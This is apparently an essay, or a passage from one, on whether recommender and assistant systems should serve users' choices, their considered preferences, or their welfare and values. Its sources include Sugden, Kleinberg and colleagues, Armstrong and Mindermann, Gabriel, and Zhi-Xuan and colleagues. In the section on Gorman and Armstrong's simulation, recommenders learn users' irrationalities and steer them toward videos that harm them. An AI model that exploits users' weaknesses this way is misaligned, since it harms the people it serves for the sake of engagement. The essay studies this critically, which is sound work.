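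If they are right, a designer who looks for considered preferences may sometimes find that there are none. Someone who reflects carefully might favour the apple after lunch and the Mars bar at five o'clock. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification needs no inner agent. It can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on how well she reasons. But the student with the mug could make her valuations consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. The critique applies less to someone who has already thought through a particular temptation, like the woman who decided on a free morning that ten minutes of news was enough.

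### Opportunity and the right to be wrong

Robert Sugden, one of the three economists behind this critique, would instead promote opportunity, by which he means that each person should be able to satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on when she comes to choose. He defends this standard against a critic in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*. Under it, the worker should be able to get an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five, and nobody needs to decide which of them she really wants. A responsible agent, in Sugden's terms, regards all her future preferences as her own, even those she can't foresee or wouldn't now approve of.

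Economists have long praised markets for "consumer sovereignty", and Sugden takes the phrase seriously. It gives a person's decisions an authority that doesn't depend on their being good for her. Like a sovereign, she says what she wants and others carry it out, without an adviser deciding how much weight her wishes deserve. On this view the market's merit is that producers supply what people will pay for, "whether their reasons for wanting it are good, bad or non-existent". In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defence of his 2018 book, Sugden holds that opportunity takes priority over welfare.

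Many people who believe in such a right make exceptions to it. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) describes "soft" paternalism, which lets the state stop people harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, as with young children. A supernormal stimulus would have to be overwhelming for this exception to cover an ordinary adult, since someone who eats a candy bar they half regret has still chosen to eat it.

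The right also protects people from interference more clearly than it entitles them to service. A grocer who declines to stock the factory food wrongs nobody, because customers can buy it elsewhere. Customers have more reason to complain if he stocks it but secretly arranges the shop so that they don't notice it. A tool that takes a person's instructions and then quietly does something else for her own good is closer to the grocer who hides the food.

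### The people who would do the correcting

Reason's *A Paternalist Worries About Paternalism* asks Sarah Conly, a philosopher who defends paternalism, how anyone can trust her to decide how much the whole population eats if she can't be trusted to decide how much she eats herself. A fair answer is that the same fallible people may judge better when they are away from the temptation. A committee that meets at ten in the morning to plan school lunches, for example, isn't hungry and has no food in front of it.

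People who would correct others' choices from a distance still have motives of their own. Yudkowsky thinks superstimuli are a serious problem but doubts that governments can solve it. He argues that regulators advance their careers by preventing failures spectacular enough to reach the newspapers, and the slow harm from an addictive product seldom gets that coverage. Evolved desires also affect the people doing the correcting. If people want status for its own sake, some will enjoy being seen to protect others whether or not the protection works. A company, too, has its own reasons to conclude that spending more time with its product is good for users.

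Whitman, in *Against the New Paternalism*, adds that correcting someone's choices means siding with one of that person's desires against another. Someone may want both the cigarette and healthy lungs, and anyone who favours the lungs has to explain why that interest should win. He also thinks that advocates of intervention overlook the bargains people strike with themselves, such as allowing a dessert only after a run. Correction may still work in some cases, but a fair assessment has to compare people's flawed choices with the flawed decisions that would replace them.

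### People who stay away from temptation

One of the first replies to *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* directly challenged the need for intervention. The economist Robin Hanson almost certainly wrote it, since a later commenter discusses the point with "Robin" and is promised a post the following morning. Hanson's *Bias on Self-Control Bias* (2007) then makes the same argument.

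People who know that candy bars tempt them too much can choose a workplace without a candy machine and avoid malls that sell ice cream. Another commenter had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he strongly suspected he would become addicted, so a game's reputation for being addictive can also reduce its sales. Hanson concludes that restrictions don't help people who know their weakness and can commit themselves in advance. Someone who wants restrictions has to show that people underestimate their problems with self-control.

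He cites two economics papers in support. One, from 2002, finds that in realistic conditions such problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only if people are partly unaware of them. The other, from 2004, studies the contracts that firms offer to customers who want one thing in advance and another at the time. It finds that these customers lose out only if they are naive about this, but also that the contracts predicted for partly naive customers match those used by health clubs, credit card companies, casinos and several other kinds of business. For example, if a gym charges $10 a visit or $60 a month, someone who expects to go ten times a month will take the monthly plan, and if she goes only four times she pays $15 a visit. If real contracts fit customers who make this kind of mistake, the 2004 paper that Hanson cites is evidence for the bias he asks others to prove.

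In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) argue that people exaggerate how far their future preferences will resemble their present ones. A man who has just eaten a large lunch, for example, may not expect to want ice cream that evening, and so see no need to keep it out of the house. Rabin counts failure to recognise one's own present bias, the pull of whatever is attractive now, as a separate error. He favours taxing behaviour that leads to unhealthy habits. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve notes that this proposal invites the charge of paternalism.

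Hanson accepts that some people underestimate their self-control problems, but he suspects that others overestimate them and that economists have largely ignored this second group. He later cited a 2011 theoretical paper in which people who never learn how much self-control they have end up underestimating it. The direction of the error may therefore differ between people and between products, so it has to be measured, as researchers have since tried to do for phone use.

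Knowing about a weakness also doesn't help people who can't avoid the temptation. One commenter complained that grocery stores put candy where customers have to queue. Hanson agreed in the comments on his own post that markets might supply too few ways to commit in advance, even if everyone judged their weakness correctly. In that case, he would have regulators make commitment easier, which leaves the choice with the customer.

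### Paying for a locked door

Suppose the woman who scrolls past midnight pays for an app that locks her phone at eleven. At half past eleven, she asks the app to unlock it. Both the purchase and the request are her choices, so a designer who has promised to respect her choices has to override one of them.

Sugden's standard favours the later request, and in his formal work the opportunity to restrict one's future opportunities has no value. He admits that markets can't be relied on to satisfy a wish for constraint. A competitive market that sells her the lock will also sell her a way round it. *Future Selves*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, mentions lists that compulsive gamblers can join so that casinos will keep them out. Such a list works only if the casino has to refuse them when they later want to bet.

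Sugden was replying to Christian Schubert, who objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that this standard dismisses self-constraint, which many people value. Sugden accepts that some people would choose constraints that others enforce, that this isn't always irresponsible, and that his standard may need amending to cover it. But he regards such cases as exceptional, and finds it odd that critics dwell on them when people are far more often inconsistent without wanting any constraint.

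Whether such cases are exceptional is a factual question, and Sugden gives no count. Some means of self-control are compatible with his view. A person who takes an appetite-reducing drug can still buy the cake but wants it less. His view has difficulty when someone asks another party to refuse her later. Whitman's complaint about taking sides then applies equally to a designer who opens the lock and one who keeps it shut, because opening it favours what the woman wants at half past eleven over what she wanted when she paid.

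Some economists would treat the two women as separate people, one of whom harms the other. Rasmusen (2012) points out that this view can justify paternalism even if the person discounts the future consistently, as standard economics assumes. Sugden rejects this view because he thinks of her as one continuing person who is responsible for both decisions. But one continuing person can also make a binding agreement, such as a lease. A lock that she can cancel with a day's notice would let her change her mind without letting every impulse count as a change of mind.

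### Choice without click-counting

Most of the arguments for respecting what people choose count against a recommender system that maximises clicks, even though it may seem the purest way of doing so. Infante and colleagues discuss Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's example of a cafeteria where customers are more likely to take whatever food the director displays most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler point out that the director can't give people what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends partly on her display. The shop's software also influenced what its customers chose. Once it put the factory food at the top of the page, half the customers took it, and sales of that food then reflected the ranking as well as their tastes.

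Inferring a settled preference from those sales repeats the mistake Sugden finds in the purifiers. Software that does this also does the job of an adviser, whom Sugden's sovereign customer does not need. A customer who pauses over a photograph of a car crash has not ordered anything. The company that decides what the pause meant knows little about her evening and earns money if she stays, so the doubts about correctors' knowledge and motives apply to it too.

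Nobody has to open an app with such a feed, which is a good reason not to ban it. But a woman who keeps the app because her sister sends messages through it has only chosen the whole app over not having it, and her choice is weak evidence about which posts she wants first. A designer who wants to respect her decisions can let her pick how the feed ranks posts, follow her instructions, enforce the locks she sets and make it easy to leave. He still has to put something at the top for everyone who never opens the settings, and he can't work out what it should be from respect for choice alone.

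## The case for serving considered preferences

One answer is to put at the top of the feed whatever the user would want there on reflection. People who hold this view agree with the defenders of choice that the user should set the standard, but share the critics' doubt that her clicks reveal it. They have to explain what makes a considered preference more truly hers than an impulse, and how a system that mostly has data on behaviour could infer what she would conclude.

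### Wanting to want

The best-known starting point for this view is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt calls second-order desires. For example, someone might want to want to concentrate on her work. If she wants the desire to concentrate to be the one that moves her to act, she has what he calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition.

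An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the article explains how Frankfurt applies the distinction to addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and she wants the desire to abstain to win. The "wanton" addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care how it ends. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. All three take the drug. The woman who scrolls past midnight could be like any of them, and her phone would record the same activity in each case. If she is like the unwilling addict, the feed that keeps her awake also keeps her from acting on the desire she sides with. If she is like the wanton, she sides with neither desire, so a designer will find no second-order volition to serve.

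Another philosopher, Gary Watson, asked in 1975 why a desire about a desire should have any special authority. The woman's wish to be someone who wants sleep is one more desire, and she might doubt it too. Watson thought the authority comes from her judgment about which option is better, not from one desire being about another. Many defenders of considered preferences reply to this kind of worry by specifying the conditions under which a person must form a preference for it to count.

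### Preferences under better conditions

The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. For example, a woman who already knew everything would not need to read the news, but she might still want her ordinary self to read it for ten minutes.

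Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his uninformed self to drink clear fluids. His desire for milk is real, but satisfying it would harm him by a standard he would accept once someone explained it.

Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to humanity in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, about what a very powerful AI should aim at. He begins with a person who wants a diamond and chooses box A because she believes the diamond is in it. If the diamond is in box B, then in a sense she wants box B. The AI would extend this reasoning to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes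 agree, which is what "coherent" refers to, and hold back where they conflict.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to get someone to accept her own extrapolated wish. The woman's ten minutes of news is a very short distance from what she wants now, since she has already reached that conclusion on a free morning. A view that she would reach only after centuries of thought, and that would horrify her today, is very distant. As the distance grows, acting on the extrapolation resembles following her wishes less. Feed designers can keep to short distances, where they can check the answer by asking her.

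Sugden's critique still applies to anyone whose reflection doesn't settle on one answer, and the capacity to reflect may itself be a flawed product of evolution. But a designer needs a way to detect a user's considered preference before weighing it against these doubts.

### An impulsive part and a reflective part

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user whose actions differ from what she wants on reflection. They assume that the company cares only about making users happy, in order to see what goes wrong without a profit motive. The user sees an endless feed, one item at a time, and two parts of her share control. The impulsive part reacts only to the current item, while the reflective part looks ahead. Four numbers describe how she and the feed fit together:

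- *v* is the average value of an item to her while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to go on to the next. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to stop eating.

Before she opens the app, the reflective part estimates what the whole session will be worth, including the time it won't control, and she opens the app only if the estimate is positive. After each item, the impulsive part takes over with probability *p*, and she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides, and she leaves if she has had enough.

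On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items, and each gives her a net gain of *v* − *W*. After that the items are worth nothing to her, but she goes on until one of them fails to trigger the impulse. That takes *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average, and each costs her *W*. So for a session she is willing to start,

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

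Suppose she can use a feed about her hobby or a feed of celebrity gossip. Both have a *v* of 4 and a *W* of 1, but their values of *p* and *q* are swapped.

| | Hobby feed | Gossip feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she still wants more, *q* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of an impulse to go on, *p* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items she wants | 5 | 2 |
| Further items she sees on impulse | 1 | 4 |
| Length of session | 6 | 6 |
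| Value of session | 14 | 2 |

The average session has six items on both feeds but is worth seven times as much on the hobby feed. Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a company couldn't tell the feeds apart by length even if it logged a million sessions on each.

Suppose the company changes the hobby feed, and the average session grows from six items to nine. If *q* has risen to 0.875, she wants eight items and sees one more on impulse, and the session's value rises from 14 to 23. If *p* has risen to 0.8 instead, she still wants only five items and sees four more on impulse, so the value falls from 14 to 11. The company sees the same 50 per cent increase in session length in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider re-ranking the feed with a browser plugin would face the same problem if he used only behavioural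 data.

If a company kept raising *p*, her sessions would lengthen until they reached 20 items, at *p* = 0.9375. The session would then be worth nothing to her, and any further increase would make her stop opening the app, just when her use was at its highest. The model thus explains a familiar pattern in which some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

A feed that appeals more to impulse can also be more valuable, because posts that make people want another may also be funnier. If the value of an item in the hobby feed rises steadily from 4 at *p* = 0 to 4.8 as *p* approaches 1, the value of a session rises from 15 at *p* = 0 to 16 at *p* = 0.5, then falls. A feed can also keep people longer and serve them worse without appealing to impulse. Kleinberg and his co-authors mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

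The model generously assumes that the user correctly predicts the average value of a session, so she never opens an app that she should expect to make her worse off. If she believed that *p* was 0.8 for the gossip feed when it was really 0.9, she would expect a value of 2 and get −3. The model also treats the reflective part's judgement as her actual preference. Kleinberg and his co-authors adopt this as a perspective and do not derive it from her behaviour.

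### From predicting behaviour to inferring mental states

The same three researchers, with the economist Jens Ludwig, later argued that the difficulty extends far beyond feeds. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always kept just a few small bags in the house. The pantry reliably restocks the milk and finds him new foods he likes. But it was meant to learn his preferences, and it learns only what he will eat. Because he eats whatever is there, it replaces the small bags of Doritos with large ones and then orders more of them.

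Inferring a mental state, such as a preference, from behaviour is called an inversion problem. The designer of a system cares about the mental state, but the data record only the behaviour. A submarine commander faces a similar task with sonar. He knows only how long each sound takes to return, and he needs physics, including how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, to turn those times into distances. A system that learns from people similarly needs psychology to explain how mental states produce behaviour.

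Proponents draw their best evidence from an audit of Facebook. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends outside the user's ethnic or religious group, even after the auditors allowed for users' interest in the content. Yet in a survey, the same users valued posts from both groups about equally. The auditors didn't find the same ranking bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, which users consider more deliberately. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase people's bias toward their own group. These results suggest that the feed had learned a bias that users showed in quick reactions but did not endorse, although people may be unwilling to admit such a bias in a survey.

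Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. A click takes little thought, whereas reading an article to the end or commenting on it usually takes more. If a type of post gets many clicks but few people finish it, the clicks may reflect automatic reactions more than considered preferences. Giving more weight to the slower behaviours would help, but automatic reactions bias those somewhat too. To estimate what someone would do without any automatic reaction, a designer needs a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as people deliberate more.

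Small surveys can also help. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the pantry could apply the finding to similar people who were never surveyed. The inference doesn't have to be perfect. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure how much more often people click on a search result because it is near the top. Correcting for this improved search engines, even though much else about searchers' minds remained unknown.

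The four researchers say that most of the methods they call for do not yet exist. Psychologists usually establish the direction of an effect, but a ranking system needs an estimate of its size for each person. *MindZero* (2026) treats a related task, inferring a user's current beliefs and goals from her actions, as a problem in probability. An assistant watches what she does and gives more weight to the beliefs and goals that would make those actions likely. According to the paper, the full calculation can be impossible in practice, because the possible mental states are unlimited and working out what a person would do in each takes a lot of computation.

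A more basic difficulty, which a faster computer wouldn't remove, is that different explanations can predict the same behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a woman loves her feed and that she can't stop using it. Under either explanation, she has a 90 per cent chance of going on to another item. Watching her go on to one more item, or a thousand more, gives the observer no reason to favour either explanation.

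### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and failures of self-control. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her further would add no information.

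Even this observer can't work out what she wants, because any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce her behaviour. The planner could simply be one that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. If she scrolls when the phone is by her bed and sleeps when it is in the kitchen, she may love the feed but not enough to get up, or she may want to sleep but be unable to resist a phone within reach. Moving the phone to other places would give the observer more data, but both explanations could be made to fit it.

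Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

- She wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
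- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of her behaviour. None can be much shorter, because an explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. If we take a sensible explanation and reverse both her wants and the way she acts on them, we get another of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour. So we can't use simplicity to determine even whether she wants to sleep or to stay awake.

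Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to describe biases in great detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider using evolutionary biology to infer human preferences, but they think it would be extremely hard in practice. If behaviour that looks irrational now was a good solution in the ancestral environment, biologists could perhaps work out what the planner is like and subtract its effects. They also object that this approach wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as what evolution selected for, which would make a couple's use of contraception a mistake.

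Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most people assume that a man who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that his anger is a bad sign.

This is a serious objection to any claim that behaviour alone can reveal considered preferences, but it doesn't favour click-counting. A company that treats clicks as preferences also makes an assumption about the planner, namely that users reliably choose what they want.

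### Recommenders that know a user's weaknesses

To solve the inversion problem, a designer has to teach a system about people's biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what the system might do with that knowledge.

Each day their simulated recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user. Each video has ten features, scored from 0 to 1. Five relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five relate to irrationalities, such as the use of cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers for her tastes and her susceptibility to each trick. If *D* is the distance between the video's preference features and hers, and *E* is the same distance for irrationalities, the probability that she watches to the end is e raised to the power −*D*² − *E*². A close match on irrationalities therefore raises this probability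 as much as a close match on preferences.

Only taste affects her welfare, though. Watching a video gives her a reward of 10 − 100*D*², while doing something else gives her 0, so a video benefits her only if *D*² is below 0.1. Suppose a manipulative video has *D*² = 0.2 and matches her irrationalities exactly, while another video has *D*² = 0.05 and *E*² = 0.5. She will finish the first with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.58, but she loses 10 by watching the first and gains 5 by watching the second. A recommender optimised to get her to finish videos will pick the first, even though it harms her.

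Gorman and Armstrong compared four recommenders with this goal. One started with no information about the user, one was given her preferences, one was given her irrationalities, and one was given both. All four could learn more from what she watched. A fifth, "aligned" recommender was given her preferences and picked the video that suited them best. The results are averages over 150 simulated users.

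The recommender given both preferences and irrationalities got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos. The one that started with neither began below 40 per cent and improved. The two recommenders given only preferences or only irrationalities did equally well, as the symmetry of the formula would suggest, and their results fell between those of the first two. The aligned recommender got users to finish only about 46 per cent.

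Users did best with the aligned recommender, which gave them an average reward of about +3. The other four left users worse off than if they had done something else, and the one that started with full information about users' preferences and irrationalities gave them about −2.4. Of these four, the recommender that started with only the preferences did the least harm, but it did more as it learned the irrationalities. The one that started with only the irrationalities did more harm at first and improved as it learned the preferences. Both moved towards the result of the recommender with full information.

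Gorman and Armstrong infer that an AI is more dangerous when it has learned people's irrationalities than when it has learned their values. A system that has learned only what users value has to offer them some of it to achieve its goal, whereas one that has learned only their weaknesses can exploit them without giving anything in return. They think developers should therefore have systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour.

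The numbers support a narrower conclusion, because the simulation gives irrationality features no value by definition, so a recommender that exploits them is bound to waste users' time. The best recommender differs from the rest in its goal. The one with complete information about users' tastes still harmed them, because it used that information to keep them watching. The simulation didn't include a recommender that used information about users' weaknesses to protect them, such as by leaving out cliffhangers at bedtime. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who plans to solve the inversion problem inside a company that earns money from viewing time, because the company could use the same model of bias to discount impulses or to trigger them.

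### Breaking the tie

A few questions would distinguish the hobby feed from the gossip feed, which even a million session lengths can't do. If the company asks the woman how many items she meant to see, her answers will average five for the hobby feed and two for the gossip feed. It could also ask how worthwhile each session was and compare her answers with the sessions' lengths. By the formula Kleinberg and his co-authors derive, three-item sessions on the hobby feed are worth about 6 on average, and eleven-item sessions about 27. On the gossip feed, value peaks at just under 4, in sessions of three or four items, and sessions of eleven or more leave her worse off.

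The company can also learn from how users respond to a prompt to take a break, which returns control to their reflective part. If many of them leave, impulse was probably keeping them there. If the average session gets longer while fewer people open the app, the feed has probably become more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making low regret the target, since nobody regrets time on an app they never open.

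But answering a survey and leaving at a prompt are also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to all behaviour. Someone may be ashamed of liking gossip and so say that she wanted two items. The answers break the tie only if we also assume that what she says in a calm moment is a better guide to her preferences than what she does in bed. Gorman and Armstrong list other possible assumptions, such as that moral values outrank tastes, or that a person's preferences should exclude her unconscious prejudices. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

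A designer also can't simply adopt the user's own view of when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Lerman adds that a feed may reshape the values a person draws on when she reflects, so a survey of long-standing users may partly measure the feed's influence on what they care about.

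Defenders can answer that anyone who builds such a system has to make assumptions, and that the user can supply the most important one herself. If she tells the app to give more weight to what she says on a Saturday morning than to what she taps at midnight, the designer doesn't have to decide which better reflects what she wants. She could also be wrong, but she can change the instruction later. Field tests of feeds built on stated or ideal preferences can then show whether people are happier with them.

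Kleinberg et al. also argue that a system should account for its uncertainty about what a user wants. In their pantry example, when it is unclear whether the owner loves Doritos or can't resist them, the system should allow for both possibilities. A designer can then look for actions that help a lot if one explanation is true and do little harm if the other is. Suppose a break prompt spares a user of the gossip feed three of her four unwanted items, a gain of 3, and annoys a user of the hobby feed, a loss of 0.2. The prompt then does more good than harm if more than about one user in sixteen is like the gossip reader.

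## The case for serving welfare, values or social norms instead of preferences

Even if a designer could find out exactly what each user would want after careful reflection, some users would still want cruel or pointless things. The philosopher David Hume held that a person can know all the facts and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including harm to herself or others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, uses Hume's point to argue that preferences can be unsafe to satisfy even after they have been corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning. Critics who agree want designers to aim instead at people's welfare, their values, or norms that everyone affected could accept.

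### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. Suppose a man has an AI assistant that plans his dinners and orders his groceries. When he set it up, he gave himself a weekly sugar limit because his doctor had warned him about diabetes. Most evenings, he asks it to add a chocolate pudding to the next day's order.

| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
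| Instructions | Add exactly what he types |
| Expressed intentions | Add one pudding, even if he types "11" by mistake |
| Revealed preferences | Learn the habit and add the pudding before he asks |
| Informed preferences | Order what he would want if he were rational and knew the risks |
| Interests or well-being | Order whatever is best for him |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines that |

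Instructions fail when people ask for the wrong thing, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intentions can be foolish or unethical even when a system identifies them correctly. Revealed preferences are flawed in a less obvious way, because people adapt to what they can get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. If the man had lived for twenty years near a shop that sold no fresh vegetables, his past orders would seem to show that he disliked vegetables.

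Gabriel sees more merit in well-being. Most accounts of it include health, nutrition, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he thinks people disagree less about this list than about what it is rational to pursue. He suggests that AI should at least not act against human interests. But he doesn't regard well-being as a complete target, because what is in someone's interest isn't always what they ought to do. For example, an assistant devoted to a mother's well-being might tell her to get the sleep she needs when she ought to sit up all night with her sick child.

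The remaining option is to serve moral values, which someone has to choose. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that people need to choose these values collectively, since otherwise some will impose their views on the rest.

### Why a ranking of options leaves too much out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the view they reject "preferentism". They divide it into four theses, and think that most work on aligning AI assumes at least two of them:

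- People act, roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as they can.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. AI systems should do so too.
- A system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- A system serves many people well by satisfying the sum of their preferences.

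Engineers often turn the thesis about behaviour into a formula. A person picks option *c* with a probability proportional to

exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best one. If *β* is 0, choices are random. Suppose *β* is 1 and the man orders pudding on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the tenth. By the formula, pudding is worth about 2.2 more to him than fruit, and the evening with fruit was a random slip. But it may have been the one evening when he thought about his doctor's warning.

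Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic, not random. They would explain many of these errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention, and give more weight to choices that follow longer deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is consistent with any set of wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think their approach may also ease this difficulty, because it restricts the mistakes an observer can attribute to people.

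Even a perfect ranking of a person's preferences would omit the reasons for them. One man may order pudding because he eats it with his daughter, and another because he is bored. They order the same thing until the daughter goes away to camp, when only the second man still wants pudding. To capture such differences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling choice in three stages. People evaluate the options by several criteria, weigh those criteria against one another where they can, and then decide.

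Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, an extra hundred dollars a year in one country should make that person prefer it, and for many people it wouldn't. A single utility score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

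Expected utility theory also gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having. It can help the man get the most pudding for his money, but not decide whether he should want pudding.

The thesis about many people has a theorem behind it, which John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If every person and the system itself maximise expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

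*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

The theorem assumes that everyone's preferences are complete, and adding them up fairly requires some way to compare one person's utility with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that either condition holds. They also warn that adding up preferences can hide an injustice. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers don't notice anti-Semitic tropes, a chatbot trained on their ratings will probably repeat them.

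They concede that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. (The pudding is a harder case, because the man is trading an evening's pleasure against his health years later.) They also concede that training on ratings often works better than its usual description suggests. Raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, and someone can recognise a helpful answer without wanting it for himself. On this reading, developers are already teaching their systems a standard, and the ratings are evidence of what that standard requires.

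### What a good assistant owes the man with the puddings

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. In their view, a good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person who faces them, respects the values behind a request, and won't help anyone harm others. They don't discuss meal planning, but their account has fairly definite implications for it.

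On the first evening, the assistant might tell the man that a pudding would take him over his sugar limit and ask whether he still wants it, since it may be for his daughter or his latest blood test may have been fine. If he says yes, the assistant orders it without secretly substituting a sugar-free version. It also doesn't start offering him pudding at nine o'clock because he usually accepts. If he is torn, it can explain how a pudding a day would affect his risk of diabetes and let him decide. But if he asks it to slip nuts into a dessert for a guest with a nut allergy, it should refuse.

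The role of a good assistant doesn't tell a designer when to stop a reminder that helps on the first evening but is nagging by the fiftieth. Proper conduct also varies with the role. A sweet shop's app need only fill the order correctly and describe the ingredients truthfully, while a hospital's menu system might properly refuse a pudding to a patient about to have surgery.

When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its norms. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and they think self-interest can often support such agreements. For example, the rival factories that kept making their food sweeter might both accept a limit if each trusted the other to keep to it. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate reason to write rules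 in advance. It argues that people are reasonably good at stating principles of rational choice but bad at acting on them, so a system that copies their behaviour will also copy their lapses.

### How a value differs from a preference

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the critique to companies and markets. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure captures less of what the user cared about than the one before. The paper proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions of values that include the reasons for them and how they relate to one another. Philosophers call a concept such as honesty or health "thick" because it both describes and evaluates, whereas "better" only evaluates.

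Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed one such model, in which values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". On this definition, a person's values are what she pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her. "Pudding over fruit" is a preference because it ranks two options, while "taking time over food with my daughter" is a value. The value explains why the man orders the pudding, and it applies to options he has never considered, such as a picnic. He can also defend or revise it in an argument. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant that he wants to live healthily. Before optimising his blood tests, the assistant could ask what he cares about, which may be vitality and joy in physical activity.

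They argue that writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough. For example, a student may ask a chatbot instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, while refusing would help the student learn. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the chatbot may treat similar requests differently.

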